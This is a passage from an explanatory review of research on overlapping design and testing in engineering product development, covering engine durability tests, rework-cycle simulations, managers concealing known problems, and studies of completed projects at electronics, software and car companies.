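Qian and colleagues also describe how total cost changes as the company lengthens its upstream tests, assuming it makes the best choices about everything else. The curve is first convex, bending upwards like the bottom of a bowl, and then concave, still rising but less and less steeply. It therefore has only one lowest point. In some cases this is at zero, and the company should skip upstream testing. Otherwise, a manager can extend testing a little at a time until total cost stops falling. This avoids the risk that Loch and Terwiesch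 found when companies increase overlap in small steps, which is that they get stuck at a poor compromise.

### A test that reveals little until halfway

The phone tests found most faults in the first few days, which makes overlap fairly safe. Durability tests tend to find faults late, because parts take time to wear out. Tahera and colleagues studied such a case at the British diesel-engine maker through 18 interviews with eight engineers between 2011 and 2014.

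One of the company's most expensive tests checks whether the cylinder head, the casting that closes the top of the cylinders, will crack after years of heating and cooling. Engineers run an engine on a test bed and rapidly change the temperature of its coolant. Each cycle takes seven minutes, and the engine has to complete at least 8,500 cycles, which takes about 1,000 hours. With daily stops for readings, the test lasts 57 days. Engineers then inspect the engine a final time for wear, leaks and cracks.

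They usually can't save time by ending the test early. If one part breaks, they tend to replace it and carry on, because they still want to know how long the others will last.

Redesigning the cylinder head and its gasket for the next phase of the project takes around eight weeks. The engineers said that the test produces no significant results in its first 28 days and that most of the fatigue appears in the second half, so they advised against starting the redesign before day 28. Starting on day 28 might require up to 14 days of rework to address what the rest of the test revealed.

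Tahera and colleagues propose using a computer simulation to predict the rest of the test. The simulation runs alongside the real engine for the same number of cycles, but much faster. At each reading, engineers compare the two and adjust the simulation until it predicts the next measurement correctly. They then use it to simulate the cycles the engine hasn't yet completed.

For the cylinder head, the engineers would build the simulation from the first 28 days of results and records of older engines. They would spend seven days correcting it against daily readings and one more day simulating the remaining 3,000 to 3,500 cycles. The redesign could start around day 36, based on a forecast of how the test will end.

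The real test still runs to the end, so it can show that the forecast was wrong. But a simulation corrected against only one week of visible fatigue may not predict a crack that starts in the seventh week. Tahera and colleagues answer that the company has run most of its tests for many years and understands them well. That argument is convincing for a modified version of a familiar engine, but less so for a new type. They also accept that some parts, such as seals, may be too complicated to simulate accurately.

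### Day 28 or day 36

The inequality d_e + d_x < d_t lets us compare the two starting dates for the 57-day test. If the redesign starts on day 28 and needs 14 days of rework, the left side is 42 days, so overlap saves 15 days. If it starts on day 36, overlap saves time as long as the rework takes less than 21 days.

The later start beats the earlier one, though, only if it brings the sum below 42, so its rework must take less than six days. The table assumes that the redesign itself takes 56 days.

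| Redesign starts | Rework | Redesign finishes |
|---|---|---|
| After the test, day 57 | None | Day 113 |
| Day 28 | 14 days | Day 98 |
| Day 36 | 10 days | Day 102 |
| Day 36 | 6 days | Day 98 |
| Day 36 | 3 days | Day 95 |

Waiting eight days for the simulation saves time only if it prevents more than eight days of rework. Tahera and colleagues expect the benefit to be greatest around day 36, and they expect waiting longer to save only a few more days of rework. If they are right, starting later is probably better, but they base this on the engineers' estimates, not on a trial of the method.

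The 14 days are also the most rework the engineers expected, not the average. If starting on day 28 usually led to only seven days of rework, the project would usually finish on day 91. If the company waited until day 36 to start, the project couldn't finish before day 92, even with a perfect simulation. The company might still prefer to wait, because it would pay for less wasted design work and face less risk of a bad surprise.

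Tahera and colleagues also write that 14 days of rework would double the length of the redesign and could make the overlapped project longer than the sequential one. This doesn't fit their statement that the redesign takes eight weeks, but it would make more sense if the redesign took two. Engineers who started a two-week redesign on day 28 would finish on day 42 and then have to wait for the test to end. Another 14 days of rework would take them to day 71, the same day they would have finished by working in sequence, with twice the redesign work.

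### Ten thousand simulated test programmes

Tahera and colleagues also simulated a longer series of engine tests, including vibration, fatigue and wear. Ideally the company would run these in sequence, because each informs the next. In the overlapped version, the fatigue test can start as soon as a computer simulation of the vibration test is accurate enough. If the vibration test later contradicts the simulation, the engineers have to repeat the fatigue test.

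A Monte Carlo simulation ran each version of the project 10,000 times, with durations that varied randomly from run to run. The wear test, for example, took between 8 and 12 days, most often around 10. The simulations also used different probabilities that an early start would lead to rework.

| Version | Chance of rework | Average duration | Standard deviation | Finished within 25 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
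| In sequence | None from overlap | 28.9 days | 0.94 days | Almost never |
| Overlapped | 50% | 24.05 days | 3.07 days | 56% |
| Overlapped | 40% | 23.35 days | 2.58 days | 65% |
| Overlapped | 30% | 23.0 days | 2.29 days | 73% |
| Overlapped | 20% | 22.8 days | 1.96 days | 81% |

The standard deviation measures how far a typical run is from the average. Overlap shortened the series by about five or six days but made its length two to three times more variable. Loch and Terwiesch found the same pattern in their simulations.

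Reducing the chance of rework from 50 to 20 percent shortened the average duration by only a little over a day, but it raised the chance of finishing within 25 days from 56 to 81 percent. Better predictions are therefore more useful to a company with a delivery date than the average alone suggests.

Overlap is still worthwhile in this example despite the wider spread, because the whole range moved so much earlier. The company could be 80 percent sure of finishing within about 30 days if it worked in sequence, and within 26 days if it used overlap with a 30 percent chance of rework.

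These figures illustrate how the method works but aren't evidence that it saved the company time. Tahera and colleagues invented the durations to keep the real ones confidential. They also ignored knock-on rework, in which repeating one test forces engineers to repeat others that depend on it. Including it would probably make the overlapped version slower and even less predictable. The sequential version is also an ideal, because the company's engineers already overlapped their tests, by amounts that varied a lot between projects. The gain over their normal practice would therefore probably be smaller.

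The simulation has no missed faults either. Whenever an early start rests on a wrong prediction, someone finds out and repeats the work.

### Why the company overlaps anyway

The cylinder-head test evolves slowly, and the redesign is highly sensitive to its results because a change to the head affects much of the engine. Krishnan and colleagues recommend splitting up the information or working in sequence in such cases, but the engine maker still overlaps the two stages.

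One reason is how long it takes to get parts. In *Improving overlapping between testing and design in engineering product development processes*, an earlier paper on the same company, Tahera, Earl and Eckert (2013) report that engineers allow three months to buy the components for the cylinder-head test and another month to build the prototype and do other work around the test. With two months of testing, a single round takes six months. To have parts ready for the next round, the company has to order them before the current test ends, and it can't order them without at least a proposed design.

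Another reason is that the schedule fixes the dates of the gates but not when tests start. If a supplier delivers a part late, the test starts late, and because it has to run for its full length, it also ends late. Several projects share the test beds, so a test that overruns can delay another project. The gate review still takes place on the planned date, and the engineers begin the next redesign with whatever results they have.

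The company sometimes keeps to the schedule by testing a substitute part. It might use a standard component, or machine a part from solid metal when the final version will be cast. This gives engineers some early information, but they still have to test the real part before they can approve the product.

Tahera and colleagues conclude that the company has no choice but to overlap. That is true for a team mid-project, with a delivery date ahead and a test that started late. But the project's planners could order long-lead parts sooner, leave more time between gates, or book the test beds for longer, although each would cost money or delay the launch.

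Ordering parts early also adds a risk that isn't counted in the 14 days of rework. Suppose the company orders new cylinder heads based on an early proposal, and a crack appears in the last week of the test. The engineers may need only two weeks to change the design, but the replacement parts could take another three months to arrive. A three-month delay would cancel out the 15 days saved on each of six projects.

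## Simulations of errors that are found late or hidden

Most of the models described so far assume that somebody finds every fault before the project ends. Other researchers have built simulations that follow each piece of work through checking, correction and release. These simulations can also count the faults that people find late, hide or never find.

### Finished work that isn't finished

Project managers usually divide work into what is done and what remains. Cooper's *The Rework Cycle* (1993) adds "undiscovered rework", which is work that everyone believes is finished but that contains an error nobody has found. For example, a kitchen plan with the wrong ceiling height counts as finished until the fitter arrives with the units and finds the error.

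Once somebody finds the error, the drawing becomes known rework, and the planner has to redo it. The new version may also contain an error, in which case the process repeats. Cooper calls this loop the rework cycle.

Suppose that people get a share q of the work right each time they do it. The rest, 1 − q, needs a second attempt, (1 − q)² needs a third, and so on. Compared with a project in which nobody makes mistakes, the total work is

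1 + (1 − q) + (1 − q)² + … = 1/q

A project takes 1.25 times as much work if q is 0.8 and five times as much if q is 0.2. In the projects that Cooper's consulting firm analysed, q ranged from about 0.9 to below 0.1. Commercial software needed the least rework and military aerospace the most, typically at least four full rounds. Companies rarely call in consultants when a project is going well, as Cooper acknowledges, so most projects probably do better than these.

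Errors typically went undiscovered for between a quarter and three quarters of the planned design time. In a design phase planned to last a year, other people would therefore build on the faulty work for three to nine months.

Undiscovered rework also makes progress hard to measure. By Cooper's estimates, an honest manager might report that a project is 90 percent complete when the real figure is 75 or 80 percent. The reported figure can then stay at 90 percent for a long time, because the errors people discover cancel out the new work they finish. Project managers call this the 90 percent syndrome. One of Cooper's clients, with 1,000 people on a project, complained of a "lost year" in which reported progress stayed at about 70 percent. In Cooper's model, real progress rose from roughly 30 to 60 percent that year.

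Another client used to test a prototype only after most of the work was complete. It began testing much earlier, which made testing more expensive but reduced the total time and cost of its projects. Cooper gives no figures for this case, and the client had acted on analysis by Cooper's own firm. In Cooper's simulations, finding errors sooner helped less when q was very low, because people redid the work under the same conditions that had caused the errors.

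### Two late chip projects

In *Overcoming the 90% Syndrome* (2003), Ford and Sterman use the term "90% syndrome" for projects that reach about 90 percent completion on schedule, then stall and take around twice as long as planned. A senior manager told them that the average product at one company took 225 percent of the planned time, and that forecasts were accurate "plus or minus a project".

They studied two computer chip projects, which they call Python and Rattlesnake. The company planned to finish Python in 39 weeks. The project stayed close to schedule for 20 weeks and was 73 percent complete at the original deadline. Progress then slowed from 1.8 to 0.9 percent a week, and the project ended in week 69.

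Rattlesnake's 34-week schedule left no time for rework. The project appeared to be 79 percent complete at the deadline, but tests of the prototype revealed major problems, so the designers had to revise the chip. Tests of a second prototype revealed more problems that required another round of revisions, and the project ended in week 81.

Inexperience doesn't seem to explain the delays. Python's staff had good training in concurrent development and worked in teams drawn from several departments.

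### How a task moves through the model

To find out what had gone wrong, Ford and Sterman (1997, *Dynamic Modeling of Product Development Processes*) simulated the Python project as four phases: defining the product, designing it, testing prototypes, and checking reliability and quality. Each phase consists of many small tasks, such as writing a line of code. They compare the tasks to sheets of paper that a manager moves between boxes on a desk.

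A sheet starts in the "In" box. When somebody completes the task, the sheet moves to a box of work to be checked. If a checker finds an error, the sheet goes to the box for corrections and then returns for another check. Otherwise, the checker approves it. Approved sheets wait until there are enough to release to the next phase. Chip designers, for example, have to finish nearly all of their code before anyone can make a prototype.

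The number of errors a check finds is

tasks checked × chance that a task needs rework × chance that the checker notices

If 30 of 100 tasks need rework and the checker notices 80 percent of the errors, 24 tasks go back for correction and 6 faulty ones move on. People in the next phase build on those 6, so some of their work will be wrong too.

If somebody in a later phase traces a problem back to one of the 6 sheets, that sheet returns to the phase that produced it. The two groups first have to agree on what is wrong, which is a separate step in the model called coordination. The original group then redoes the task, which goes through checking and release again. If nobody traces the problem, the fault becomes an escaped error.

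The model treats each task as either right or wrong. *Modeling rework cycle* (Rahmandad, Hu and Ratnarajah, 2008) compared such models with one in which a task can contain several errors, and showed that such assumptions affect the results.

The model represents overlap with a curve for each pair of phases. The curve shows how much of the later phase's work people can do once they have a given share of the earlier phase's results. Ford and Sterman asked four members of the Python team to draw the curve between product definition and design. The marketing representative and the product architect, who supplied the specifications, thought the designers could start early. The designer and the design manager thought they needed most of the specifications first. This disagreement had caused conflict and delay in earlier projects.

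The simulation closely reproduces Python's slowdown even though it assumes that the project always has enough staff. Late errors can therefore delay a project even without a staff shortage. But matching Python's progress is only weak evidence that the model gets the number of escaped errors right.

### Faster, cheaper and worse

Ford and Sterman then varied the overlap between and within all the phases. Their "50 percent more overlap" means that people can do three quarters of a phase's work at a point where they could previously do half.

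The first 50 percent of extra overlap shortened the project by 22 percent. The next 50 percent shortened it by another 6 percent, and overlap beyond that saved almost no time. A project as long as Python would go from 69 weeks to about 54, and then to about 50.

The first step also reduced total work, which counts a task each time someone does it, from 1.55 to 1.27 times the project's scope. Escaped errors rose from 5 to 6.7 percent of scope. In a project with 1,000 tasks, people would do 1,270 tasks instead of 1,550, but customers would receive 67 faulty ones instead of 50. Some of these faults are features that don't work as designed, and others are designs that don't match what customers wanted, such as a chip that uses too much power.

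A project that ends with more errors can need less work, because errors that nobody finds cause no rework. Suppose that 30 percent of tasks contain an error each time people do them, and that a single check catches 80 percent of the errors. Including repeats, 100 tasks then take about 132 attempts, and about 8 of the finished tasks still contain an error. If the check catches only 60 percent, the project looks more efficient because it takes about 122 attempts, but about 15 of the finished tasks contain an error.

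Missed errors can explain only part of the drop in Ford and Sterman's simulation, though. Per 1,000 tasks, the project releases 17 more errors and saves 280 tasks of work. To account for the whole saving, each of those errors would have had to take more than 16 tasks of work to correct.

Ford and Sterman attribute the drop to where people find errors. With more overlap, the later phases do much of their work before anyone can find the errors in the earlier work it depends on. People may discover a design error only when they test the finished prototype. They then have to correct the design, redo the layout and build a new prototype before they can repeat the test. This could reduce total work if people fix many errors in one long round instead of a few in each of several short ones. But a long round also involves more work, and the paper doesn't make clear why the saving should outweigh it.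 An earlier version, *Overcoming the 90% Syndrome* (Ford and Sterman, 1999), concludes that errors cause additional rework in more overlapped projects. A manager therefore shouldn't count on overlap to make a project cheaper.

### Keeping known problems quiet

An error also stays in the work if somebody finds it and doesn't report it. *The Liar's Club* (2003), a companion paper by Ford and Sterman, takes its title from the nickname for weekly meetings at a defence contractor, where the team leaders all hid that they were behind schedule. Each hoped that someone else would admit to a problem first, because the deadline would then move and the others could catch up without taking any blame.

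Other companies had similar habits. A manager at a car maker said a basic rule of its engineering culture was "don't tell someone you have a problem unless you have the solution". Engineers at an electronics company delayed reporting problems because each report required time-consuming paperwork.

In the simulation, people who hide a known error approve the task and pass it on as if it were correct. The base case for Python assumes that staff in the first three phases hide half of the problems they find. Ford and Sterman compared hiding no problems with hiding all of them.

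With full concealment, the project seems to advance faster for most of the original 39 weeks. Tests then expose so many errors that reported progress falls for 10 weeks. The project ends after about 77 weeks, 15 weeks later than with no concealment. Total work rises from 1.34 to 2 times the project's scope, and escaped errors rise from under 1 percent to 6.8 percent.

These error rates may be too low, because the model assumes that the final tests catch and report every error a test can reveal. The errors that escape are mainly mistakes in the product definition. If the specification is wrong, a chip can pass every test and still not be what customers wanted. Real tests also miss ordinary faults.

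More overlap makes concealment more harmful, as the share of tasks that reach customers with an error shows.

| Share of known problems hidden | Base overlap | 50% more overlap |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 1.4% |
| Half | 5% | 6.7% |
| All | 6.8% | 9.8% |

Extra overlap raises escaped errors by roughly 35 to 45 percent in every row, which is only 4 more errors per 1,000 tasks if people hide nothing but 30 more if they hide everything. In this model, a company whose staff report problems promptly can overlap its phases with little loss of quality.

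Concealment also reduces the time that overlap saves. Ford and Sterman write that 50 percent more overlap saves almost 30 weeks with no concealment and only 11 weeks with full concealment. The first figure is probably too high, because their chart of project durations goes no lower than 70 percent of the base case, or about 48 weeks for a 69-week project. So a project that takes 62 weeks without concealment could save only about 14 weeks. Concealment would still reduce the saving, but by much less than they state.

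### Why managers stay silent

Ford and Sterman compare the managers' situation to a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both lose if both do it. Here, managers cooperate by staying silent about problems, which is bad for the company, and betray each other by exposing them.

The paper describes the payoffs only in words, so the numbers in this table are invented. They represent how well a meeting turns out for each of two managers, A and B.

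| | B stays silent | B exposes A's problems |
|---|---|---|
| A stays silent | A: 1, B: 1 | A: −3, B: 3 |
| A exposes B's problems | A: 3, B: −3 | A: −2, B: −2 |

If both stay silent, the schedule stands and nobody gets the blame. If only A speaks up, the deadline moves because of B, and A gains time to fix problems in private. If both speak up, senior management is angry with both.

If A and B met only once, A would do better to expose B whatever B did. But they meet every week and will probably work together on the next project, so B can retaliate. A gains 2 points by speaking up today, but loses 3 points at every later meeting if the two then expose each other. With these numbers, A does at least as well by staying silent if the chance of another meeting is at least 40 percent each time, and for most colleagues it is much higher.

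Hiding problems can also be self-reinforcing, because managers who do it successfully tend to win promotion, and the delays they cause can lead the company to set even tighter deadlines. Problems that involve several teams go unnoticed. On one car project described in the 1999 version, the electrical systems together needed twice as much power as the alternator could supply, which the teams could discover only by sharing their figures.

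Ford and Sterman doubt that training alone would help, because each manager has sensible reasons to stay silent about problems. They suggest rewarding people who report them early. Shared design software can also make problems harder to hide. Boeing, for example, used it to find places where different aircraft systems overlapped in space.

### Problems that keep coming back

Information can arrive late even when nobody wants to hide it. *Information hiding in product development* (Yassine, Joglekar and colleagues, 2003) examines the design of a car's interior. Engineers gave the stylists feedback every week but received updated surfaces from them only about every six weeks. Between updates, the engineers solved problems based on the old surfaces. Each update reopened some of those problems and created new ones, so the number of open problems fell, jumped and fell again. Yassine and colleagues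 call this design churn. In their simulation, six-weekly updates led to about 10 percent more work than weekly ones. They suggest more frequent updates for the parts that cause the most trouble, such as the instrument panel, as well as adding staff or making the parts less dependent on each other. The simulation shows how churn can arise, but it doesn't reproduce the actual project's history.

Tests can cause a similar problem when design cycles overlap. McCarthy (2008) simulated repeated rounds of designing, building and testing in *Phantom Work*. If the next round begins too soon, engineers may miss or ignore lessons from the last test. They may also create "phantom errors", which lead to unnecessary rework when connected parts change at different speeds. For example, after a test shows that a bracket doesn't fit a pump, one engineer might redesign the bracket without knowing that a colleague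 has already changed the pump.

### If overlap didn't make errors harder to find

Quality falls in Ford and Sterman's simulation partly because they assume that people become less likely to detect an error as overlap increases. The simulation therefore isn't evidence for that assumption.

The assumption comes from their interviews with engineers at a large manufacturer, who said they sometimes put parts from an early prototype into a later one because the new parts weren't ready. Some had postponed their analysis of how a part might fail, or expected to do it less thoroughly, because they were short of time.

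A small drop in detection can let many more errors escape. In the example with a single check, escaped errors rise by a third if the check catches 72 percent of errors instead of 80. That is about as large as the increase in Ford and Sterman's simulation when overlap goes up by 50 percent.

If detection stayed at 80 percent and people made no more mistakes than before, about 8 tasks in 100 would still go out with an error, however much the phases overlapped. Overlap would affect only the length of the project and the amount of rework. But people who work from preliminary information may well make more mistakes. If 40 percent of tasks contained an error instead of 30 percent, about 12 in 100 would go out with an error with the same check. The 100 tasks would also take 147 attempts instead of 132, so the company would see some of the damage in its costs.

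The limited time savings don't seem to depend on the assumption. Ford and Sterman describe no effect of overlap on detection in the 1999 version of the model, but 25 percent more overlap still shortened the project by only 7 percent, while 25 percent less lengthened it by 34 weeks, or 49 percent. The comparison is rough because they changed the overlap in a different way and didn't report escaped errors.

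Whether overlap makes detection worse probably depends on why errors are missed. A checker who has only a draft specification can't tell whether a design meets the final one, and overlap itself causes this problem. A second check against the final specification could solve it, if there is time. People may also skip an analysis because a deadline is close, but that can happen just as easily in a sequential project.

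Overlap can help people find errors, as in Ha and Porteus's model of design reviews. Ford and Sterman's interviews don't separate the effects of overlap from those of a tight schedule, so their warning about quality applies most clearly to companies that overlap phases because they are already short of time.

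## What studies of completed company projects found

The results of a simulation depend on its assumptions, such as how often people miss an error. To see how overlap works in practice, researchers have compared real projects from many companies. In these projects, overlap was usually associated with faster development, especially when uncertainty was resolved early. There is much less evidence about faults, because most of the researchers measured how long projects took, not the faults customers later found.

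### Electronics and computer projects

The mathematical models predict that overlap saves more time when upstream information settles early. Terwiesch and Loch (1999), in *Measuring the Effectiveness of Overlapping Development Activities*, tested this on 140 completed projects from several electronics industries. They used regression, which can estimate how completion time varies with overlap while allowing for other recorded differences between projects. Projects with more overlap took less time, and the saving was larger when the team resolved its uncertainty early.

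Cankurtaran, Langerak and Hultink summarise further results from this study in *Managerial Decision Making in Project Acceleration*. Projects with more testing tended to be shorter when uncertainty lasted a long time, but not significantly shorter when it was resolved early. Projects with frequent milestones tended to be shorter in both groups, and those with repeated redesign tended to be longer. A team whose uncertainty lasts a long time may therefore save more time by increasing testing than by increasing overlap.

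In *Accelerating Adaptive Processes*, Eisenhardt and Tabrizi (1995) compared two strategies for speeding up development, using 72 projects, two from each of 36 computer companies. The compression strategy treats a project as a predictable series of steps that a company can plan, shorten and overlap. The experiential strategy suits unpredictable projects. The team builds several versions, tests them extensively, reviews progress often and has a powerful leader.

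The experiential strategy was associated with faster development. Overlap was too, but only in mature segments of the computer industry. Detailed planning and rewards for keeping to the schedule were not associated with faster development.

The two studies had similar findings about where overlap works best but opposite findings about redesign. Redesign was associated with faster projects in the computer study and slower ones in the electronics study. This may be because teams redesign products for different reasons. A team may build a second prototype because it planned to learn from the first, or because the specification changed after the first was built. A survey that only counts versions would not distinguish between these cases.

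### How much a significant result means

Cankurtaran and colleagues list eight studies of overlap and development speed, published between 1996 and 2005. Six of them, including the electronics study, found that overlap was associated with faster development. The other two, by Dröge and colleagues (2000) and Swink (2003), found no significant effect.

Only some of the eight studies tested whether uncertainty changes how much overlap helps, and their results are mixed. Bstieler (2005) found that overlap helped less when the technology was uncertain, but that uncertainty about the market made no difference. Tatikonda and Montoya-Weiss (2001) found that overlap helped about equally whether or not the technology was new. This result doesn't necessarily contradict the electronics study, because a technology can be new to a company and still settle early in the project.

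The number of significant results doesn't show how many weeks overlap saves. With 140 projects, a simple correlation of 0.17 between overlap and speed is statistically significant by the usual test, but it accounts for only about 3 percent of the variation in speed. A small study can also easily miss a worthwhile saving.

Comparisons between groups of projects need similar caution. Suppose researchers divide 140 projects into two groups of 70 and find a correlation of 0.3 in one and 0.2 in the other. A difference of 0.1 between groups of this size could easily arise by chance, so it doesn't show that overlap works in one group and not in the other, even though only the higher correlation is statistically significant.

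*Understanding Antecedents of New Product Development Speed* (Chen, Damanpour and Reilly, 2010) is a meta-analysis of 17 possible causes of fast development. It pools the results of many studies, which can reduce the role of chance. Features of the development process and the team had more consistent effects than features of the project or the company's strategy. The results also varied with how researchers measured speed and where they got their data, so studies of overlap may seem to disagree partly because researchers measured different things.

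### Testing software before it is complete

MacCormack, Verganti and Iansiti (2001) argue in *Developing Products on "Internet Time"* that in fast-changing markets, a team should start testing the whole product before its parts are complete. Otherwise it may find out too late that the parts don't work together, or that customers want something else. The computer study might suggest almost the opposite, that companies in these markets should avoid overlap.

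A study of 29 completed internet software projects found that the better-performing ones tended to get earlier market feedback on how the product worked. They also invested more in the product's architecture (the way its parts fit together) and had team members who had worked on several earlier generations of products.

The architecture matters because an ordinary product may be impossible to test half-built. The designers have to separate the parts likely to change from the rest and make sure the main parts can run together early. A web browser, for example, might load pages for its first users while the programmers are still working on the print function.

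These findings are consistent with the others if we distinguish early testing from early commitment. MacCormack and colleagues recommend early testing, which gives designers information sooner. A company that commits early takes the risk that the information it already has will change. Software is usually easy to change, so the downstream work has low sensitivity, and Krishnan and colleagues advise starting early and revising when evolution is slow and sensitivity is low.

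The sample is small, though, and the projects that got early feedback may also have had better teams.

### How rework turns into delay

In *Cooperative Planning, Uncertainty, and Managerial Control in Concurrent Design*, Mitchell and Nault (2007) studied what makes overlapped projects late by surveying 120 projects in healthcare and telecommunications. Each project involved redesigning a business process (the upstream stage) and developing the computer system for it (the downstream stage). For example, a hospital might change how it admits patients while programmers are already writing the admissions software.

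Rework on the software was associated with delays to the software, which delayed the whole project. Rework on the business process also delayed the software, but it had no direct effect on the project's completion. A hospital could therefore change its admissions procedure several times without delaying the project much, as long as the programmers hadn't yet built anything that depended on it.

Projects had less rework in both stages when the two groups planned together. Projects whose staff had less experience with similar projects had more rework on the business process, but not on the software. Mitchell and Nault conclude that managers can control much of the delay, because they can have the groups plan together even if they can't make their staff more experienced.

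This supports the idea in Loch and Terwiesch's model that preparation makes overlap safer. But it is survey evidence, and people who remember a project as a success may also remember its planning as better than it was.

### A best guess or a range

A survey can't easily capture what engineers tell each other when a result isn't final, so Terwiesch spent four months observing engineers at the German car maker where an executive had complained about the "kitchen planners". Terwiesch and colleagues followed ten decisions about the climate control system of a new car. They held about 100 interviews with 40 engineers and managers, sat in on meetings and read the company's records of design changes.

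They distinguish between the precision of preliminary information, which is how exact it is, and its stability, which is how likely it is to stay unchanged. In their example, a traveller flying from Philadelphia to Paris books a taxi the day before. She can tell the driver that she will arrive at 14:34, which is precise but will probably change, or between 12:00 and 18:00, which is stable but not much use to the driver. At this point she can gain precision only by giving up stability. As the journey goes on, she can give a narrower range that is still reliable.

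Engineers can coordinate overlapping work in two ways. In iterative coordination, the upstream team passes on its best guess and revises it later. The downstream team can start straight away but may have to redo its work. In set-based coordination, the upstream team passes on a range of possible results and gradually narrows it. The downstream team can rely on the range but may run out of work that it can do without an exact figure, which Terwiesch and colleagues call starvation. It can sometimes avoid this by preparing for several outcomes, which they call duplication.

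The car maker used both approaches, as four of the decisions show.

| Decision | What the upstream team passed on | Effect of a later change |
|---|---|---|
| Settings for the control software | Exact settings, revised after each round of tests | Easy to make, even after the car was sold |
| Holes in the metal wall between engine and cabin | Exact positions, revised repeatedly, and some areas where no holes were allowed | Much more expensive once the tools existed |
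| Extra heater for the cabin | A rough figure for the engine's warm water, which everyone understood as a range | Minor if the figure moved by less than 5 percent; otherwise a new heating concept |
| Device to store the engine's heat | "Yes and no" | A late switch from no to yes would have delayed the launch |

The heater engineers avoided some of the starvation by first designing the pipes and mounting, which they could do without knowing exactly how much warm water the engine would supply. Only the size of the heater itself depended on a more precise figure.

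The heat store, which could keep the engine's heat for several days, was harder because management wanted to see how customers reacted to an earlier model before deciding whether to include it. They would find out about a year before launch, too late to rearrange the engine compartment. The engineers therefore designed two versions of the compartment, one with the heat store and one without. The duplicated work cost several million euros.

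### The price of being wrong

The choice between the two approaches depends on how the cost of rework compares with the cost of waiting or duplicating work. In a simple model, a best guess has probability p of being wrong and costs R to correct if it is. Preparing for every outcome costs D, and waiting for the answer costs W. Guessing is cheapest on average if pR is smaller than both D and W.

Suppose the guess has a 30 percent chance of being wrong, preparing for both outcomes costs €3 million, and waiting costs more than that. If correcting a wrong guess costs €5 million, guessing costs €1.5 million on average, so the team should guess. If a wrong guess delays the launch and costs €20 million, the average rises to €6 million, so the team should prepare for both outcomes. These figures are invented, but the second case resembles the heat store.

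Duplication is practical only if there are few possible outcomes. The engineers could design two engine compartments, but they couldn't prepare for millions of combinations of software settings. Instead, they made the settings cheaper to change. Older versions of the control software were fixed in a chip, so any change required a new chip. The company moved the settings to rewritable memory, which added €3 to the cost of each unit. Putting the whole program in rewritable memory would have cost another €8.

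Flexibility isn't always possible in this way. To leave an empty slot for the heat store and let management decide later whether to fill it, the designers would have needed a longer or higher engine compartment, which the company refused to accept.

Toyota, whose engineers develop several versions of a part in parallel, is the usual example of set-based development. The company pays for designs it won't use in return for fewer late changes. Terwiesch and colleagues argue that a company should master both this approach and the alternative, and choose between them for each decision. They cite a 1999 study of Toyota by Sobek and colleagues as an example of research that instead treats one approach as generally superior.

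### When nobody knows what may change

A team can pass on a useful range only if it knows which results the downstream team needs. The climate engineers had to fit the air intake into a tight space beside the engine. They believed that only the engine's outer shape mattered, so the engine developers gave them an outline to work around. Problems then emerged with noise, vibration, assembly order and maintenance access, which nobody had included in the range.

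Terwiesch and colleagues call this ambiguity, meaning that engineers don't yet know all the questions they need to answer, whereas under ordinary uncertainty they know the questions but not the answers. The air-intake team revised its design repeatedly because its set-based approach had failed, not because it had decided that revision was cheaper.

If a project is this new, Terwiesch and colleagues suggest that it may be better not to overlap until the upstream team understands the problem. A company that overlaps anyway has to expect repeated changes and keep each one as easy as possible.

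The car maker wasn't well prepared for repeated changes. Every change to a released design needed formal approval, which took between ten days and a year. While engineers waited, they could be building on a design they already knew was out of date.

The process was also hard on people. One engineer had worked on the air intake for more than a year, using measurements "frozen" by earlier agreements. Eighteen changes followed, largely because of problems outside his own work, and he eventually took extended sick leave. More experienced colleagues coped better because they expected late changes. Telling engineers from the start which measurements were likely to change would probably have helped.

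### A factor of ten

Of the 18 changes to the air intake, one cost €10,000 and another, made after work on the production tools had begun, cost €190,000. The project manager's rule of thumb was that the same change became ten times as expensive with each new phase of the project. A change that cost €1,000 before work began on the prototype tools would cost €10,000 after it began, and €100,000 after work began on the production tools.

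This rise in cost is steeper than in Loch and Terwiesch's model, where the cost of a change grows in proportion to the time the downstream team has been working. It is also more abrupt, because the cost jumps when the company starts making tools. Starting early can therefore make a change more expensive even if the change comes no later. For example, if an engine designer moves a bracket in June and the company doesn't start making the production tools until July, the engineers only have to correct a drawing or a prototype. If the company started the tools in May to save time, they may have to alter a steel tool.

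The factor of ten is only a rough guide, because the 18 changes involved three parts of one car and differed in content. Some of the later changes may have been expensive for reasons other than their timing.

This study also did not measure how much of the engineers' time went into rework. The often-quoted figure of up to half of engineering capacity comes from two earlier publications that Terwiesch and colleagues cite, a 1991 book on the car industry by Clark and Fujimoto and a 1989 article by Soderberg in the *McKinsey Quarterly*. They cite the same two for the estimate that rework can use up to a third of the development budget. Both figures are upper limits, so a typical project would lose less.

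### Easy projects may get more overlap

In studies of completed projects, the companies, not the researchers, chose which projects would overlap design and testing, often for reasons that also affect how long the work takes.

Cankurtaran and colleagues tested how people make this choice by asking 88 product developers to imagine managing a new project that would normally take ten months. Some planned a minor improvement to an existing product, and others planned a highly innovative product. The company wanted to save at least 10 percent of the time in some scenarios and at least 40 percent in others.

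The developers relied more on compression, which includes overlap, when the product was a minor improvement. For an innovative product, they preferred repeated design and testing, but added compression if the deadline was very ambitious. The project was imaginary, but if real managers behave similarly, easy projects will have more overlap than hard ones.

If managers overlap simple projects more often than difficult ones, overlap could appear to save time even if it had no effect. For example, a company might have 50 simple projects that take 12 months each and 50 difficult ones that take 24, whether or not design and testing overlap. If managers overlap 40 of the simple projects and 10 of the difficult ones, the overlapped projects take 14.4 months on average and the others 21.6. The 7.2-month difference comes entirely from which projects the managers chose to overlap.

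Researchers can reduce this problem by comparing projects of similar difficulty, but only if they have measured difficulty well. The opposite error is also possible. The British engine maker, for example, overlapped testing with redesign partly because its tests started late. Across projects like that, overlap would be correlated with delay without having caused it.

Companies also tend to introduce overlap together with other changes, so when they become faster, it is hard to tell how much of the gain comes from overlap. The Japanese car makers that Clark and colleagues studied, for example, both overlapped more and communicated better. In *An Evaluation of Research on Integrated Product Development*, Gerwin and Barrowman (2002) point out that overlap increases the need for coordination, so companies combine it with shared tools and teams from several departments.

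Some companies may be able to overlap stages because they are already good at development. An experienced team can settle its design early, finish early and give the next team reliable information to start from. Overlap might still help such a team, but another company wouldn't gain the same experience by copying it.

### The projects that never finish

A database of completed projects leaves out abandoned ones, so it would miss any project that a company gave up on because overlap caused too much rework.

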